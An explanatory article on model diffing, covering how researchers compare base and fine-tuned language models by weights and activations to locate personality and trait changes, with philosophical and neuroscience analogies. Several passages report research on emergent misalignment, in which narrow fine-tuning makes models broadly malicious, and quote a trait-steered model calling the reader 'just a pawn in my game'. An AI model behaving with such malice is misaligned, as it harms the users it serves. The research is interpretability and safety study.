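# Locating trait changes by comparing the weights and activations of base and fine-tuned language models

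## Base models, post-training and where a trait change could be found

Further training can change a language model's character. The model may become more agreeable, more cautious or, in some experiments, malicious on subjects that the training never covered. To find out what changed inside the network, researchers compare the model before and after this training, a practice called model diffing. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, suggest that this could be easier than explaining a whole network, because fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, chosen set of texts) takes far less computation than the original training and so should change less.

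### Weights and activations

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Its weights are the numbers that training adjusts. A mid-sized model such as Llama 3.1 8B has about eight billion of them, and they stay fixed from one conversation to the next. Activations are the intermediate results the model computes for a given text, so they differ between sentences and between tokens.

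The computation runs through a stack of layers. For each token the network carries along a vector, 4,096 numbers long in Llama 3.1 8B, and every layer reads that vector and adds something to it. The running sum is the residual stream. To compare two models by their activations, researchers feed both the same text, take the residual stream at the same layer and token, and subtract:

δ = h(fine-tuned) − h(reference)

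In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) compare the activations of base and fine-tuned models at the middle layer, where they expect the richest representations.

Comparing weights requires no input text. Subtracting one model's weights from the other's, number by number, gives a single set of eight billion differences. Weight differences are easy to confuse with activation differences. *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Ma, Zhang and Weng, 2026) places the "personality vectors" from *Personality Vector* (Sun, Baek and Kim, 2025) in the model's internal representation space, but Sun and colleagues compute them by subtracting weights.

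Fine-tuning changes only a model's weights, so in that sense every trait acquired this way is "in" the weights. Researchers still have to find out which weights matter, or at what point in the computation an agreeable reply diverges from a neutral one.

### What post-training changes

A base model has had only the first stage of training, predicting the next token in a huge body of text. It continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prompts the base version of Llama 3.1 405B with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The output begins correctly with George W. Bush, then moves on to the governor of Florida, an online gambling law, plant breeders' rights and facts about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

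Post-training covers everything after the base stage and, in Lambert's account, uses three methods. Instruction fine-tuning trains the model on example exchanges until it answers in question-and-answer form. Preference fine-tuning works on whole replies and pushes the model towards those people prefer. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards improves performance on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. Preference fine-tuning contributes most to what a user would call an assistant's character, and Lambert credits it with the warm and engaging manner that people now expect.

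His figures are also relevant to the assumption that post-training changes a model little. Reinforcement learning for the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 took 147,000 GPU-hours, about 5% of the 2.8 million used to train its base model. But individual experimental runs in large-scale reinforcement learning research now take 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours, and he expects the trend to continue. The assumption is safer for most trait studies because their fine-tuning is brief. Sun and colleagues, for example, used 10,000 dialogues for each trait level.

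### How researchers measure a trait

A trait here means a stable tendency to respond in a characteristic way across many situations. Most studies borrow the Big Five from human psychology: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Sun and colleagues turned the 44 items of the Big Five Inventory into interview questions, let the model answer in ordinary dialogue and had a GPT model score the answers from 1 to 5. They chose this format because language models often rate themselves unreliably. Their Llama model scored 4.24 for agreeableness before any trait training. The version fine-tuned on agreeable dialogue scored 4.69, and the version fine-tuned on disagreeable dialogue scored 1.33. As a check independent of the questionnaire, they also asked each model to describe itself in 300 words and analysed its word use with LIWC-22, a text-analysis program.

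Researchers also usually use a model as grader to measure properties that no questionnaire covers. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) study malicious behaviour using a grader that rates each reply for alignment and coherence. A reply counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. The grader agreed with GPT-4o on 97.8% of 678 samples. The result still depends on the denominator, since one model's misaligned share is 6.6% of coherent replies but 4.8% of all replies.

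Questionnaire scores are fragile. Ma and colleagues show that equivalent wordings of a neuroticism item draw different ratings from an unchanged model, and that grading open-ended answers gives a different estimate again. Self-reports also predict behaviour poorly. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) compared self-reported traits with performance on tasks inspired by real situations. About 24% of the associations were statistically significant, and 52% of those ran in the direction expected of humans, when 50% would do so by chance. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) separates two reasons why self-report and behaviour might agree. A stable state of the model may shape both, or the self-report may still be in the prompt when the behavioural test begins.

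Even a well-measured change in a personality score doesn't show where in the model the change lies, because the same score could result from fine-tuning, prompting or intervening on activations. Sun and colleagues shifted Big Five scores both by fine-tuning and by describing the personality in the prompt, which leaves the weights unchanged. When they compared the prompted model with the fine-tuned ones on the questionnaire items, the cosine similarity of the activations stayed above 0.90 across the layers (1 would mean the same direction), though this measure is not very sensitive for models derived from the same base model. *Mechanistic Personality Analysis of LLMs* (2026) reports detectable shifts on most of the Big Five from interventions on activations, with no retraining.

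### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

Researchers need units with a meaning to say more than that 4,096 numbers differ. A common working assumption is that concepts correspond to directions in activation space, so that a flattering reply, for instance, has a larger component along one particular direction. A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 directions at right angles to one another. A language model presumably represents many more concepts than that, which it can do if the directions overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines this superposition as requiring both that the directions overlap and that a single decoder can still recover each concept's value to a stated accuracy.

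One of their examples is small enough to work through by hand. Take three concepts, say flattery, caution and French, and only two dimensions, with the directions at 120° to one another:

- flattery: (1, 0)
- caution: (−1/2, √3/2)
- French: (−1/2, −√3/2)

A text with flattery at strength 2 and nothing else has the activation (2, 0). Taking the dot product of this activation with each direction gives 2, −1 and −1, and setting negative values to zero recovers the correct strengths of 2, 0 and 0. If flattery and caution are both present at strength 1, the same procedure gives 1/2, 1/2 and 0, which identifies the right concepts but halves their strengths. If all three concepts are present at equal strength, the directions cancel to (0, 0), and no decoder can distinguish this text from one that contains none of them. The arrangement works as long as the concepts are "sparse", meaning that few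 are active at once.

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover such directions from the activations alone, without a list of concepts. It is a small network, typically of two layers, as *GPT and Prejudice* (2025) describes. The encoder turns each activation into a longer list of values, nearly all of them zero. The decoder multiplies each value by a learned direction and adds up the results, and training pushes that sum towards the original activation. Each entry in the list is a latent. In the toy case a good autoencoder would end up with three latents whose directions lie 120° apart. Researchers then look at the texts on which a latent is active and give it a description in words. (A crosscoder extends the method to two models at once.)

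A latent can have a neat description even if the network doesn't use it. Shi and colleagues note that an autoencoder may split one feature into several latents. They also cite a 2026 result that is a reason to be cautious about relying on the usual scores. Korznikov and colleagues found that autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting values did almost as well as fully trained ones on several evaluations.

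### Steering and ablation

Researchers have two basic tests of whether a direction causally affects behaviour. Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model runs, to see whether the behaviour appears or grows. Ablation removes the part of the activations that lies along the direction, to see what behaviour disappears. When Drake and Eberstadt ablated a direction linked to malicious replies in a fine-tuned Qwen model, the share of misaligned replies fell from 21% to 10%, which shows that the direction contributed to the misalignment but was not its only cause.

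Superposition makes both tests harder to interpret. In the toy example, ablating flattery in a text that contains only caution, at strength 1, moves the activation from (−1/2, √3/2) to (0, √3/2) and lowers the reading for caution from 1 to 3/4. Some of an intervention's effect may therefore come from changes along neighbouring directions. Comparison with random directions of the same size helps, because it shows how much disturbance any push of that size would cause. Shi and colleagues rank claims about a feature on six levels and put steering and ablation at the fifth, provided that the behaviour changes through the claimed pathway. To reach the sixth, an account must also predict the results of interventions that were not used to fit it.

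### Model organisms and emergent misalignment

To test a diffing method, researchers need a model whose change they already know. They make one by fine-tuning a model to have a chosen property, and call the result a model organism. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* covers 33 of them, including a Qwen model that learned to prefer cats from training on number sequences, and models trained on documents with false facts about baking. The paper also warns that training on one narrow subject leaves unusually strong traces, so a method that works on model organisms may not work on models with ordinary post-training.

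Emergent misalignment is broadly malicious behaviour that appears after a model is trained on examples that are bad in one narrow way, such as harmful medical advice or code with unacknowledged security flaws. For models trained on insecure code, Drake and Eberstadt cite reported rates of roughly 20% of responses for GPT-4o and about 50% for GPT-4.1.

### The reference model

Every difference is a difference from some earlier model, and the choice of that reference model decides what the difference contains. Suppose a developer turns a base model B into an assistant A, and a researcher then fine-tunes A into a model T with some trait. For the weights, and for the activations on any given text,

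T − B = (A − B) + (T − A).

Much research on traits measures only T − A and calls A the base. Sun and colleagues use "base" and "pre-trained" for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is already instruction-tuned. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, "base" means whatever model came before the fine-tuning, usually a chat model. Minder and colleagues compare the true base version of Gemma 2 2B with its chat version, which measures A − B.

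One practical reason to start from an assistant is that a true base model may not answer the questions. Drake and Eberstadt could not use the base version of Qwen's coding model because it tended to produce code where their grader needed prose. With the general-purpose Qwen2.5-32B, they ran both the base and instruct versions to rule out that their effect was a by-product of assistant training.

The looser usage affects what one can conclude. According to *The Personality Illusion*, assistant-trained models score higher than base models on self-reported openness, agreeableness and self-regulation, and lower on neuroticism. Earlier post-training therefore probably contributed to the Llama model's agreeableness score of 4.24 before trait training. Sun and colleagues studied an instruct model, so their evidence can't show whether its representations of the Big Five came from pretraining or assistant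 training, though they take their results to suggest that pretrained models already have them.

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* includes a test on five model organisms trained on false facts, with the base model instead of the chat model as the reference, so the difference also included all of post-training. The traces were fainter against the base model, but a language-model agent with access to the activation differences identified the subject of the fine-tuning about equally well with either reference. This is probably because narrow training marks a model so strongly, but a diffuse change of character could well be lost among the other effects of post-training.

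Suppose a researcher has chosen the reference model carefully and found a set of weights or a direction in which the model with the trait differs from the model without it. The researcher still has to determine whether that difference is the trait's realizer, meaning the internal state or structure that plays the causal role by which the trait is defined, or only a side effect of training. The researcher also has to determine how far the change spreads, which could range from one direction at one layer to most of the network.

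## What would make a difference the realizer of a trait

### Causal roles and what fills them

Philosophers of mind developed the idea of a realizer in the 1960s and 1970s, while asking how a state such as pain could be a state of the brain. David Lewis (1966), in *An Argument for the Identity Theory*, uses the example of a combination lock for bicycles. "Unlocked" describes a state by its causal role, which consists of its typical causes (someone sets the combination) and typical effects (the lock opens when gently pulled). Inside the lock is a row of slotted discs. Setting the combination aligns the slots, which lets the lock open. The alignment fills the causal role, so in locks of this kind being unlocked is the same state as having the slots aligned.

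Lewis (1972), in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, gives the general form of the reasoning:

1. Mental state M is the occupant of causal role R, by the definition of M.
2. Neural state N is the occupant of R, according to physiology.
3. So M is N.

The identity follows from a definition and a discovery, so we don't have to assume it to keep the theory simple. D. M. Armstrong defended the same view in 1968. Lewis quotes his description of a mental state as primarily "a state of the person apt for bringing about a certain sort of behaviour".

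To explain the word "realize", Lewis imagines a detective who tells a long story about how X, Y and Z murdered Mr. Body. If the story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, those three realize it. If it is also true of a second trio, he is inclined to say that "X", "Y" and "Z" name nobody, because no single trio fits the roles uniquely. If the story contains a small mistake, such as the wrong time of day, the trio that fits it best still counts, provided that it fits closely enough and no other trio fits equally well.

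A trait can be described in the same way. Agreeableness has typical causes, such as a user stating an opinion or asking a favour, and typical effects, namely accommodating replies. Its realizer is whatever in the model responds to such prompts and leads to such replies. The causes and effects need only be typical. *An Argument for the Identity Theory* allows for a total paralytic who has an experience but can't show it, and for a perfect actor who acts as if he has an experience he doesn't have. Similarly, a model may remain agreeable when instructed to answer curtly, and a prompt may raise the agreeableness score of a model that training has not made agreeable.

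### Dispositions and multiple realization

Traits are dispositions, like fragility. A glass is fragile even if nothing ever strikes it. Prior, Pargetter and Jackson (1982), in *Three theses about dispositions*, hold that dispositions have a causal basis, are distinct from that basis, and are not themselves causally active. For the glass, the basis would be something like the bonding between its molecules. On this view, the bonding makes the glass shatter, and fragility is not a second cause.

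Lewis preferred to treat a disposition as a real state with effects of its own. But *An Argument for the Identity Theory* also distinguishes the state that occupies a role from the attribute of being in whatever state occupies it, and this distinction makes the dispute less pressing here. "Agreeableness" can refer either to the particular state that produces accommodating replies in one model or to the attribute of having some such state, which models with very different internals can share. Researchers who look inside a model are looking for the particular state, whichever of the two they would call the trait. "Causal basis" and "realizer" both refer to that state.

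A glass in a cupboard stays fragile because it keeps its molecular bonding. A model between conversations keeps its weights but has no activations, so the lasting basis of a trait must be in the weights and the architecture that uses them. A direction in the activations can at most be part of the process by which the trait produces a reply, or realize the temporary state the model is in while composing it.

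In *The nature of mental states*, Putnam (1975) argued that one psychological state can have different physical realizers, a view called multiple realization. He pointed out that anyone who claims pain is a brain state must find a physical-chemical state that occurs in every creature in pain, whether mammal, reptile or octopus, and that could not occur in a creature incapable of pain. The view that all psychological states are brain states would be false if even one of them, such as hunger, had different physical correlates in a mammal and an octopus. Putnam thought it overwhelmingly probable that such a case exists. He proposed instead that pain is a functional state, defined by how likely it is to lead to other states and to behaviour, given the creature's sensory inputs.

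Putnam argued that similar behaviour in two systems is some reason to suspect a similar functional organization, but a much weaker reason to suspect similar physical details. Likewise, two language models may get the same agreeableness score from quite different weights. Lewis could accept this, because he allowed that different states might occupy the same role in different species, or even in different people. A claim about a realizer therefore has to specify the model. Finding what realizes agreeableness in one fine-tuned Llama model would not show what realizes it in a Qwen model, or in a second Llama model trained on other dialogues.

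### Testing whether a part belongs to a mechanism

The causal role specifies what a realizer must do, but researchers also need a way to tell whether a given part of the network does it. In 2007 the philosopher Carl Craver proposed a test for neuroscience called mutual manipulability. Under this test, a part belongs to the mechanism behind some behaviour if changing the part changes the behaviour and changing the behaviour changes the part. If neither holds, the part is irrelevant. Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, object that nobody can cleanly test whether changing the behaviour changes the part. The behaviour of a whole depends on what its parts are doing, so any intervention that changes the behaviour also changes some of the parts directly.

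Craver, Glennan and Povich (2021), in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, answer by treating the behaviour as a process that runs from an input to an output. Their example is the roundworm *C. elegans*, which backs up when something touches its head. To show that a certain sensory neuron belongs to the mechanism, an experimenter

- silences the neuron, touches the head and finds that the worm no longer backs up normally;
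- stimulates the neuron directly and finds that the worm backs up;
- touches the head and finds that the neuron fires as the worm backs up.

The neuron's activity must also match across the experiments, in kind and roughly in amount.

For a language model, the equivalent of the touch could be a prompt that invites agreement, and the output could be an agreeable reply. Ablating a direction corresponds to silencing the neuron, steering corresponds to stimulating it, and reading the activations on ordinary prompts corresponds to recording from it. Steering can easily fail the matching condition. If a researcher adds a direction at ten times the strength that ordinary prompts produce, the result may have little to do with how the model normally comes to agree. Craver and colleagues give a biological example in which brushing the worm's head makes the neuron fire faster without killing it, whereas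 extreme stimulation can kill it.

Baumgartner and Casini construct a system that passes all these tests although the input never influences the output through the part being tested. The system can be in any of three background conditions. The part responds to the input in only one of them, and the output responds to the part only in the other two. If the experimenter happens to run each experiment in a favourable background, every test succeeds. Baumgartner and Casini propose keeping the background fixed, blocking the other route from input to output, and checking whether changing the input still changes the output. Researchers who record activations on questionnaire items and then steer the model in open conversation run a similar risk, because the direction may have different effects in the two settings. Using the same prompts for recording, ablation and steering reduces this risk.

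A part can also fail these tests and still belong to the mechanism. Craver and colleagues discuss the bottom bracket of a bicycle, the fitting in the frame that holds the pedal spindle. Without it, pedalling does not move the bicycle, yet it does not change when someone pedals, and nobody can drive the bicycle by acting on it. Similarly, a model's weights stay the same whatever the prompt, so recording the model as it runs will never show them responding. Redundancy also makes parts harder to detect. Removing one kidney may have no measurable effect on the concentration of the blood, because the other can regulate it.

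But if fixed structures count as parts, it is hard to say where the mechanism ends. Baumgartner and Casini note that cycling also depends on gravity and moderate temperatures. Similarly, an agreeable reply depends on all the weights that let the model write English, and few people would call those weights part of its agreeableness.

### From a difference to a realizer

The step from a difference between two models to a realizer needs these premises:

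1. The trained model T has the trait, and the reference model R lacks it.
2. Only the difference D separates T from R.
3. Some part of D, call it P, belongs to the trait, and any remainder is a side effect of training.
4. P is necessary and sufficient for the trait, given the rest of the network. Taking P out of T removes the trait, and adding P to R produces it.
5. P itself plays the trait's causal role, and does not merely trigger something else that plays it.

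It would follow that P is the realizer of the trait in T.

Premise 1 is often too strong. Sun and colleagues' Llama model was already agreeable before any trait training, so the reference model for their agreeable version hardly lacked the trait. The premise fits their disagreeable version much better.

Premise 2 holds for the full set of weights if the two models share an architecture and run under the same conditions. It doesn't hold for an activation difference at a single layer, since the models may also differ at every other layer.

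If D is the whole weight difference, premise 4 follows from the first two, because adding all of D to R gives T and removing all of D from T gives R. Experiments are needed to find a smaller part of D that has the same effect. Even then, the qualifier "given the rest of the network" leaves out much of what the trait may depend on. For example, the only lasting difference between a dark room and a lit one may be the position of a switch. Given the wiring and the bulb, that position is necessary and sufficient for the light, even though the bulb produces it.

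So the argument depends most on premise 5. If P plays the role and nothing else does, P is the realizer by Lewis's definition, and the other premises mainly narrow the search. If P were only a trigger, older parts of the network would perform most of the role, such as recognizing which situations call for agreement and shaping the reply to each. We can test for this by steering R along a direction it already had. If this produces the trait across the usual range of situations without P, then P probably triggers an existing structure, so evidence that training activates existing features matters here.

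### Three constructed cases

Suppose R has a component that pushes towards hostile replies with strength 3 whenever a user is rude, and an inhibitor that cancels the push, so R stays polite. Training deletes the inhibitor, and T is hostile to rude users. Restoring the inhibitor makes T polite again, and deleting it from R makes R hostile, so given the rest of the model, the deletion is necessary and sufficient for the hostility. But T has nothing where the inhibitor used to be. If the inhibitor was a weight of −3 and is now 0, subtracting R from T gives +3, and no component of T corresponds to that number. Training never changed the component that responds to rudeness and produces the hostile reply.

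A defender of the argument could reply that absences can be causes. The missing inhibitor qualifies if a cause is anything that makes a difference to the outcome. It is harder to see how it could qualify if a cause has to produce its effect through a continuous process, and Craver and colleagues leave open how inhibition and disconnection fit into such an account. On either view, the absence is not what a rude prompt triggers. The defender could also enlarge the realizer to "the old component with nothing holding it back". That is reasonable, but almost all of this larger realizer existed before training. Comparing weights would also locate the change at the inhibitor, whereas comparing activations would locate it downstream, where the net push has risen from 0 to 3.

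The second case compares one final model, T, with two reference models. Suppose a trait appears once the combined strength of two parts reaches 6, and T's parts have strengths 4 and 3, written (4, 3). One developer trained the first part and then the second, so the model before the last stage was (4, 0). Another developer trained them in the reverse order and reached exactly the same final weights from (0, 3). Neither earlier model has the trait, since their totals are 4 and 3. The difference between T and the earlier model is (0, 3) for the first developer and (4, 0) for the second.

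These differences have nothing in common, yet each is necessary and sufficient for the trait, given the rest of T. If that were enough to make a difference the realizer, the same trait in the same model would have a different realizer depending on who had trained the model. But the trait's role concerns only how T responds to prompts now, which does not depend on T's history, and neither difference fills that role alone.

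The comparison could instead use an earlier model with neither part, (0, 0), which would make the difference (4, 3). An earlier reference captures more of what the trait depends on, but also more of everything else the model has learned since. The difference between an assistant and its base model already includes the changes from learning to answer questions, and a comparison with an untrained network would also include those from learning English.

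In the third case, the strength of the trait is the product of an old part and a new one. The old part has strength 2, and training raises the new part from 0 to 3, so the trait goes from 2 × 0 = 0 to 2 × 3 = 6. Setting either part to zero removes the whole trait, so if each ablation measured a part's share, the shares would add up to 200%. If the strengths were added instead, the trait would have strength 2 + 3 = 5, with two fifths coming from the old part and three fifths from the new one.

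The Shapley value, from game theory, divides a joint result by averaging what each part adds over every order in which the parts could be introduced. Suppose a trait's strength is the product of an old part, with a value of 2, and a new part, with a value of 3. If both parts start at 0, whichever is introduced second adds the full 6, so each averages 3. If both start at 1, the trait starts at 1 and rises by 5. The old part then adds 1 if introduced first and 3 if introduced second, an average of 2, while the new part adds 2 or 4, an average of 3. The split changes from equal shares to 2 to 3, although the final model is the same. Any figure for the share of a trait that lies in the new weights therefore depends on the chosen starting point.

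Some causes work only together. In Baumgartner and Casini's example, a burning match starts a forest fire only if there is oxygen. People naturally call the match the cause because the oxygen was already there. Similarly, fine-tuning draws attention to the new factor in a product, although the old factor is just as necessary. Products are common in language models because many layers multiply one intermediate result by another.

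### Whether the difference realizes the change

One could reply that the difference realizes the change in the trait, not the trait itself. This reply handles all three cases. Where training deleted an inhibitor, the restraint changed, and the difference records that change. The two developers made different final changes, so we should expect two differences. In the product, the old part stayed at 2, so the whole increase from 0 to 6 came with the new part.

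The reply is right about what a comparison measures most directly. Baumgartner and Casini similarly point out that touching the worm's head changes the input to its reaction, but changing the reaction itself would mean something like rewiring its brain. Fine-tuning is closer to rewiring, so comparing two models provides evidence about how a disposition came to differ, while ablation and steering provide evidence about how it works while a model is responding.

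In Lewis's sense, a realizer occupies a causal role, and a trait's role runs from prompts to replies. The change from R to T does not occupy that role, because it is a relation between two models and no prompt acts on it. One could define a new role, that of turning R's responses into T's when added to R, and the difference would occupy it. This describes a difference-maker precisely and usefully, but it weakens the meaning of "realize", so one can no longer claim that the comparison has found what realizes the trait.

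A study that reports a difference between two models may be making any of three claims:

- The difference caused the change in behaviour. Researchers can support this by removing the difference from T and adding it to R, with random changes of the same size as a control.
- The difference shows where in the network the change lies. This requires evidence that a limited part of the difference has most of the effect and that other parts of similar size do not.
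- The difference is the realizer of the trait. This requires evidence that it plays the trait's role across the situations in which the trait appears, and does not merely release or trigger something older.

In the deleted inhibitor example, the claims about cause and location are true, but the claim about the realizer is false. In the product example, the difference is at most part of the realizer. Actual results usually don't support all three claims. For instance, Drake and Eberstadt's ablation can't show by itself whether the direction they removed is part of what realizes the malicious trait or only helps to switch it on.

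A developer who wants to undo a change may need to know only its cause, since subtracting the difference restores the earlier model. But to judge whether the trait could come back, the developer needs to know its realizer, because restoring the inhibitor leaves the hostile component in place, and later training could release it again.

### The search for memory traces

Neuroscientists have faced a similar problem with memory. More than a century ago, the German biologist Richard Semon introduced the word "engram" for the physical trace an experience leaves in the brain. Karl Lashley later looked for such traces by training rats on mazes and damaging selected parts of the cortex. According to *Synaptic Clustering and Memory Formation*, the lesions impaired memory wherever he made them, and he concluded that the engram is spread broadly through the brain. *Advances in fear memory erasure and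 its neural mechanisms* recounts that researchers then largely abandoned the search until ideas such as Donald Hebb's theory of cell assemblies revived it.

Lashley's results also fit another explanation. Running a maze may draw on several local traces, for sights, smells and movements, so that damage to any of them impairs the rat's performance. The same ambiguity arises if ablating any one of many components in a model weakens a trait a little.

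Later researchers set stricter criteria. *Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward* uses Josselyn and Tonegawa's definition of an engram as lasting changes that learning produces in particular groups of neurons and that allow later recall. Activity alone is not enough for neurons to qualify. Inhibiting them must also impair the memory, and artificially reactivating them must bring it back. *Identification and optogenetic manipulation of memory engrams in the hippocampus* calls the three kinds of evidence correlation, blockade and mimicry, which correspond closely to recording, ablation and steering in language models.

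Two further criteria are useful for traits. *How Does the Sparse Memory "Engram" Neurons Encode the Memory* requires engram neurons to be a small subset that a distinct memory activates selectively. By that standard, a direction that makes a model hostile but also ungrammatical and forgetful would be a poor candidate for the realizer of hostility. *Tissue clearing applications in memory engram research* lists dormancy among the criteria it credits to Semon. Dormancy means that an engram can exist while nobody is recalling anything, a condition that weights meet but activations do not.

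Even these criteria don't fully separate a realizer from a trigger. Penfield and Rasmussen found that electrically stimulating certain brain regions in epileptic patients could cause vivid recall, but this could happen even if those regions only activated a memory stored elsewhere. Experiments that reactivate engram cells have the same ambiguity. Researchers who study language models have the advantage of an exact copy of the network from before the learning. They can return chosen weights to their earlier values and leave the rest intact, whereas Lashley's lesions removed old tissue along with any new trace in it.

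## Trait changes as differences between weights

Gabriel Ilharco and colleagues introduced task arithmetic in 2022. They subtracted a model's original weights from its fine-tuned weights and called the result a task vector. Researchers could add this vector to a model's weights to give it an ability, subtract it to remove one, or combine it with other task vectors. Later work applied the same operations to traits.

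### Arithmetic with two weights

Imagine a model with only two weights. The reference model has the weights (1, 2), and fine-tuning moves them to (1.4, 1.9), so the task vector is (0.4, −0.1). Researchers can add it back at any strength α:

θ(α) = (1, 2) + α(0.4, −0.1)

- α = 1 gives (1.4, 1.9), the fine-tuned model.
- α = 1/2 gives (1.2, 1.95), a half-strength version.
- α = 2 gives (1.8, 1.8), which goes beyond anything the training produced.
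- α = −1 gives (0.6, 2.1). This is negation, which should weaken whatever the training strengthened.

One combines two traits by adding their vectors. If a second fine-tuning run produced the vector (−0.2, 0.3), the combined model would have the weights (1.2, 2.2).

Setting α = 1 rebuilds the fine-tuned model, so it can't fail, even if most of the difference is unrelated to the trait. The other operations are more informative because they produce models that nobody trained.

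Suppose the trait's strength is the product of the two weights, which is 2 in the reference model and 2.66 in the fine-tuned one. Adding half the weight difference to the reference model (α = 0.5) gives 2.34, almost exactly midway. Adding twice the difference (α = 2) gives 3.24, close to the linear prediction of 3.32. But α = 10 gives 5 instead of 8.6, and at α = 20 the second weight reaches zero and the trait disappears. So weight arithmetic can work well close to the reference model and still fail further away.

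Some evidence suggests that real models resemble the well-behaved part of this example. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026) cites a 2024 finding that the features in each layer of a merged model are roughly linear mixtures of the features in its source models. *When is task vector provably effective for model editing?* proves, in a simplified case, that adding vectors works for binary classification tasks that are aligned with or irrelevant to one another. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that addition relies on the vectors occupying nearly perpendicular parts of weight space, and that strongly negating a vector can damage general abilities.

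### Ten personality vectors

Sun and colleagues made a vector for the high and the low end of each Big Five trait, using 10,000 dialogues for each of the ten. They did this for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and training took about 40 minutes per personality. The questionnaire scores for Llama, on a scale from 1 to 5, were:

| Model | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
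|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained high | 5.00 | 4.89 | 4.48 | 4.69 | 4.38 |
| Reference | 4.24 | 3.65 | 2.80 | 4.24 | 2.57 |
| Trained low | 2.06 | 2.02 | 1.95 | 1.33 | 2.20 |

Training moved every score in the intended direction, but by very different amounts. Training for low agreeableness lowered the agreeableness score by 2.91 points, while training for low neuroticism lowered the neuroticism score by only 0.37.

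They then built 20 models from each vector, with α running from 0.1 to 2.0. The correlation between α and the score for the relevant trait was above 0.9. Agreeableness scores ranged from 1.1 to 4.9, compared with 3.0 to 4.2 for a method that changes the activations of individual neurons. General instruction-following stayed stable.

The correlation alone is weak evidence of smooth control, because a trait that switched on abruptly halfway through the range would still give a correlation of about 0.87. The results at individual values of α are better evidence. Models with α below 1 score between the reference and the fine-tuned model, and models with α above 1 exaggerate the trait in both their scores and their wording. For example, when asked to describe itself, the low-agreeableness model expressed interest only in people who could help it reach its goal at α = 1, and called the reader "just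 a pawn in my game" at α = 2.

### Subtracting a personality

If a personality vector contained only its trait, subtracting the vector for low agreeableness should make the model more agreeable. The scores after subtraction at full strength look different:

| Trait | Reference | High vector subtracted | Low vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 4.24 | 2.28 | 3.44 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.65 | 2.76 | 3.22 |
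| Extraversion | 2.80 | 1.35 | 2.75 |
| Agreeableness | 4.24 | 2.60 | 3.60 |
| Neuroticism | 2.57 | 1.30 | 1.75 |

Sun and colleagues write that subtracting a low-trait vector increased the score, but all five of their scores are below the reference model's. The vectors carry some information about direction, since subtracting the low vector always gives a higher score than subtracting the high one, but something else in them lowers both scores.

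The high vector can be pictured as c + t and the low vector as c − t, where t is the trait and c is what the two training runs have in common. Subtracting each vector changes the weights by −c − t and −c + t respectively. If scores respond roughly linearly, the average of the two resulting scores, compared with the reference, shows the effect of removing c, and half the gap between them shows the effect of t. For agreeableness, the average is 3.10, which is 1.14 below the reference, and half the gap is 0.50. The common part has the larger effect for all five traits, though only narrowly for extraversion (0.75 against 0.70).

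The common part might be chatting as somebody with a personality, which all ten datasets trained the model to do. After subtraction, the answers included disclaimers such as "As an AI, I do not have feelings", which a grader could easily score low on both openness and neuroticism. Sun and colleagues similarly suggest that every vector contains shared conversational structure and emotional expression along with its trait, so negating a vector also reduces the model's ability to hold a natural conversation.

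Their comparison of the ten vectors supports this. The cosine similarities were above 0.3, whereas two random directions in a space of eight billion dimensions would have a similarity very near zero. Vectors for opposite traits should have negative similarity if they contained only the trait. In the simplest case, where each vector is one shared component plus a perpendicular part of its own, a similarity of 0.3 means the shared component accounts for 30% of each vector's squared length.

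### Combining traits

Sun and colleagues also added five vectors at once, one for each Big Five trait. They tested all 32 combinations of high and low traits, each at four strengths from 0.1 to 0.4. They compared plain addition with two model-merging methods, which combine several fine-tuned models into one.

TIES-Merging removes conflicts between vectors. It sets the smallest changes to zero, chooses a sign for each weight, and averages only the changes with that sign. Suppose two vectors are (0.4, −0.1, 0.02) and (−0.3, −0.2, 0.2). For the first weight, the positive change is larger, so TIES keeps 0.4 and discards −0.3. Both changes to the second weight are negative, so it takes their average, −0.15. For the third weight, it drops 0.02 and keeps 0.2.

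DaRE ("drop and rescale") is a cruder method that deletes a random share of the changes and enlarges the rest to compensate. Sun and colleagues used a drop rate of one half, which might turn (0.4, −0.1) into (0.8, 0). Deleting changes makes it less likely that several vectors change the same weight.

The table gives the average correlation between the intended strength of each trait and the measured one, for the questionnaire and for word use in self-descriptions:

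| Method | Llama, questionnaire | Llama, word use | Qwen, questionnaire | Qwen, word use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describing the personality in the prompt | 0.834 | 0.289 | 0.883 | 0.364 |
| Changing neuron activations | 0.429 | 0.209 | 0.327 | 0.231 |
| Plain addition | 0.575 | 0.180 | 0.548 | 0.192 |
| Addition with DaRE | 0.646 | 0.304 | 0.613 | 0.242 |
| TIES | 0.577 | 0.209 | 0.313 | 0.103 |
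| TIES with DaRE | 0.623 | 0.282 | 0.608 | 0.248 |

Prompting controls the questionnaire scores best on both models. Addition with DaRE slightly beats it on word use for Llama, but not for Qwen.

The correlation falls from above 0.9 for a single vector to 0.575 for five, but this drop doesn't by itself show strong interference. Strengths went up to 2.0 for single vectors but only 0.4 for combined ones, and a narrower range lowers a correlation even when the underlying relationship is unchanged.

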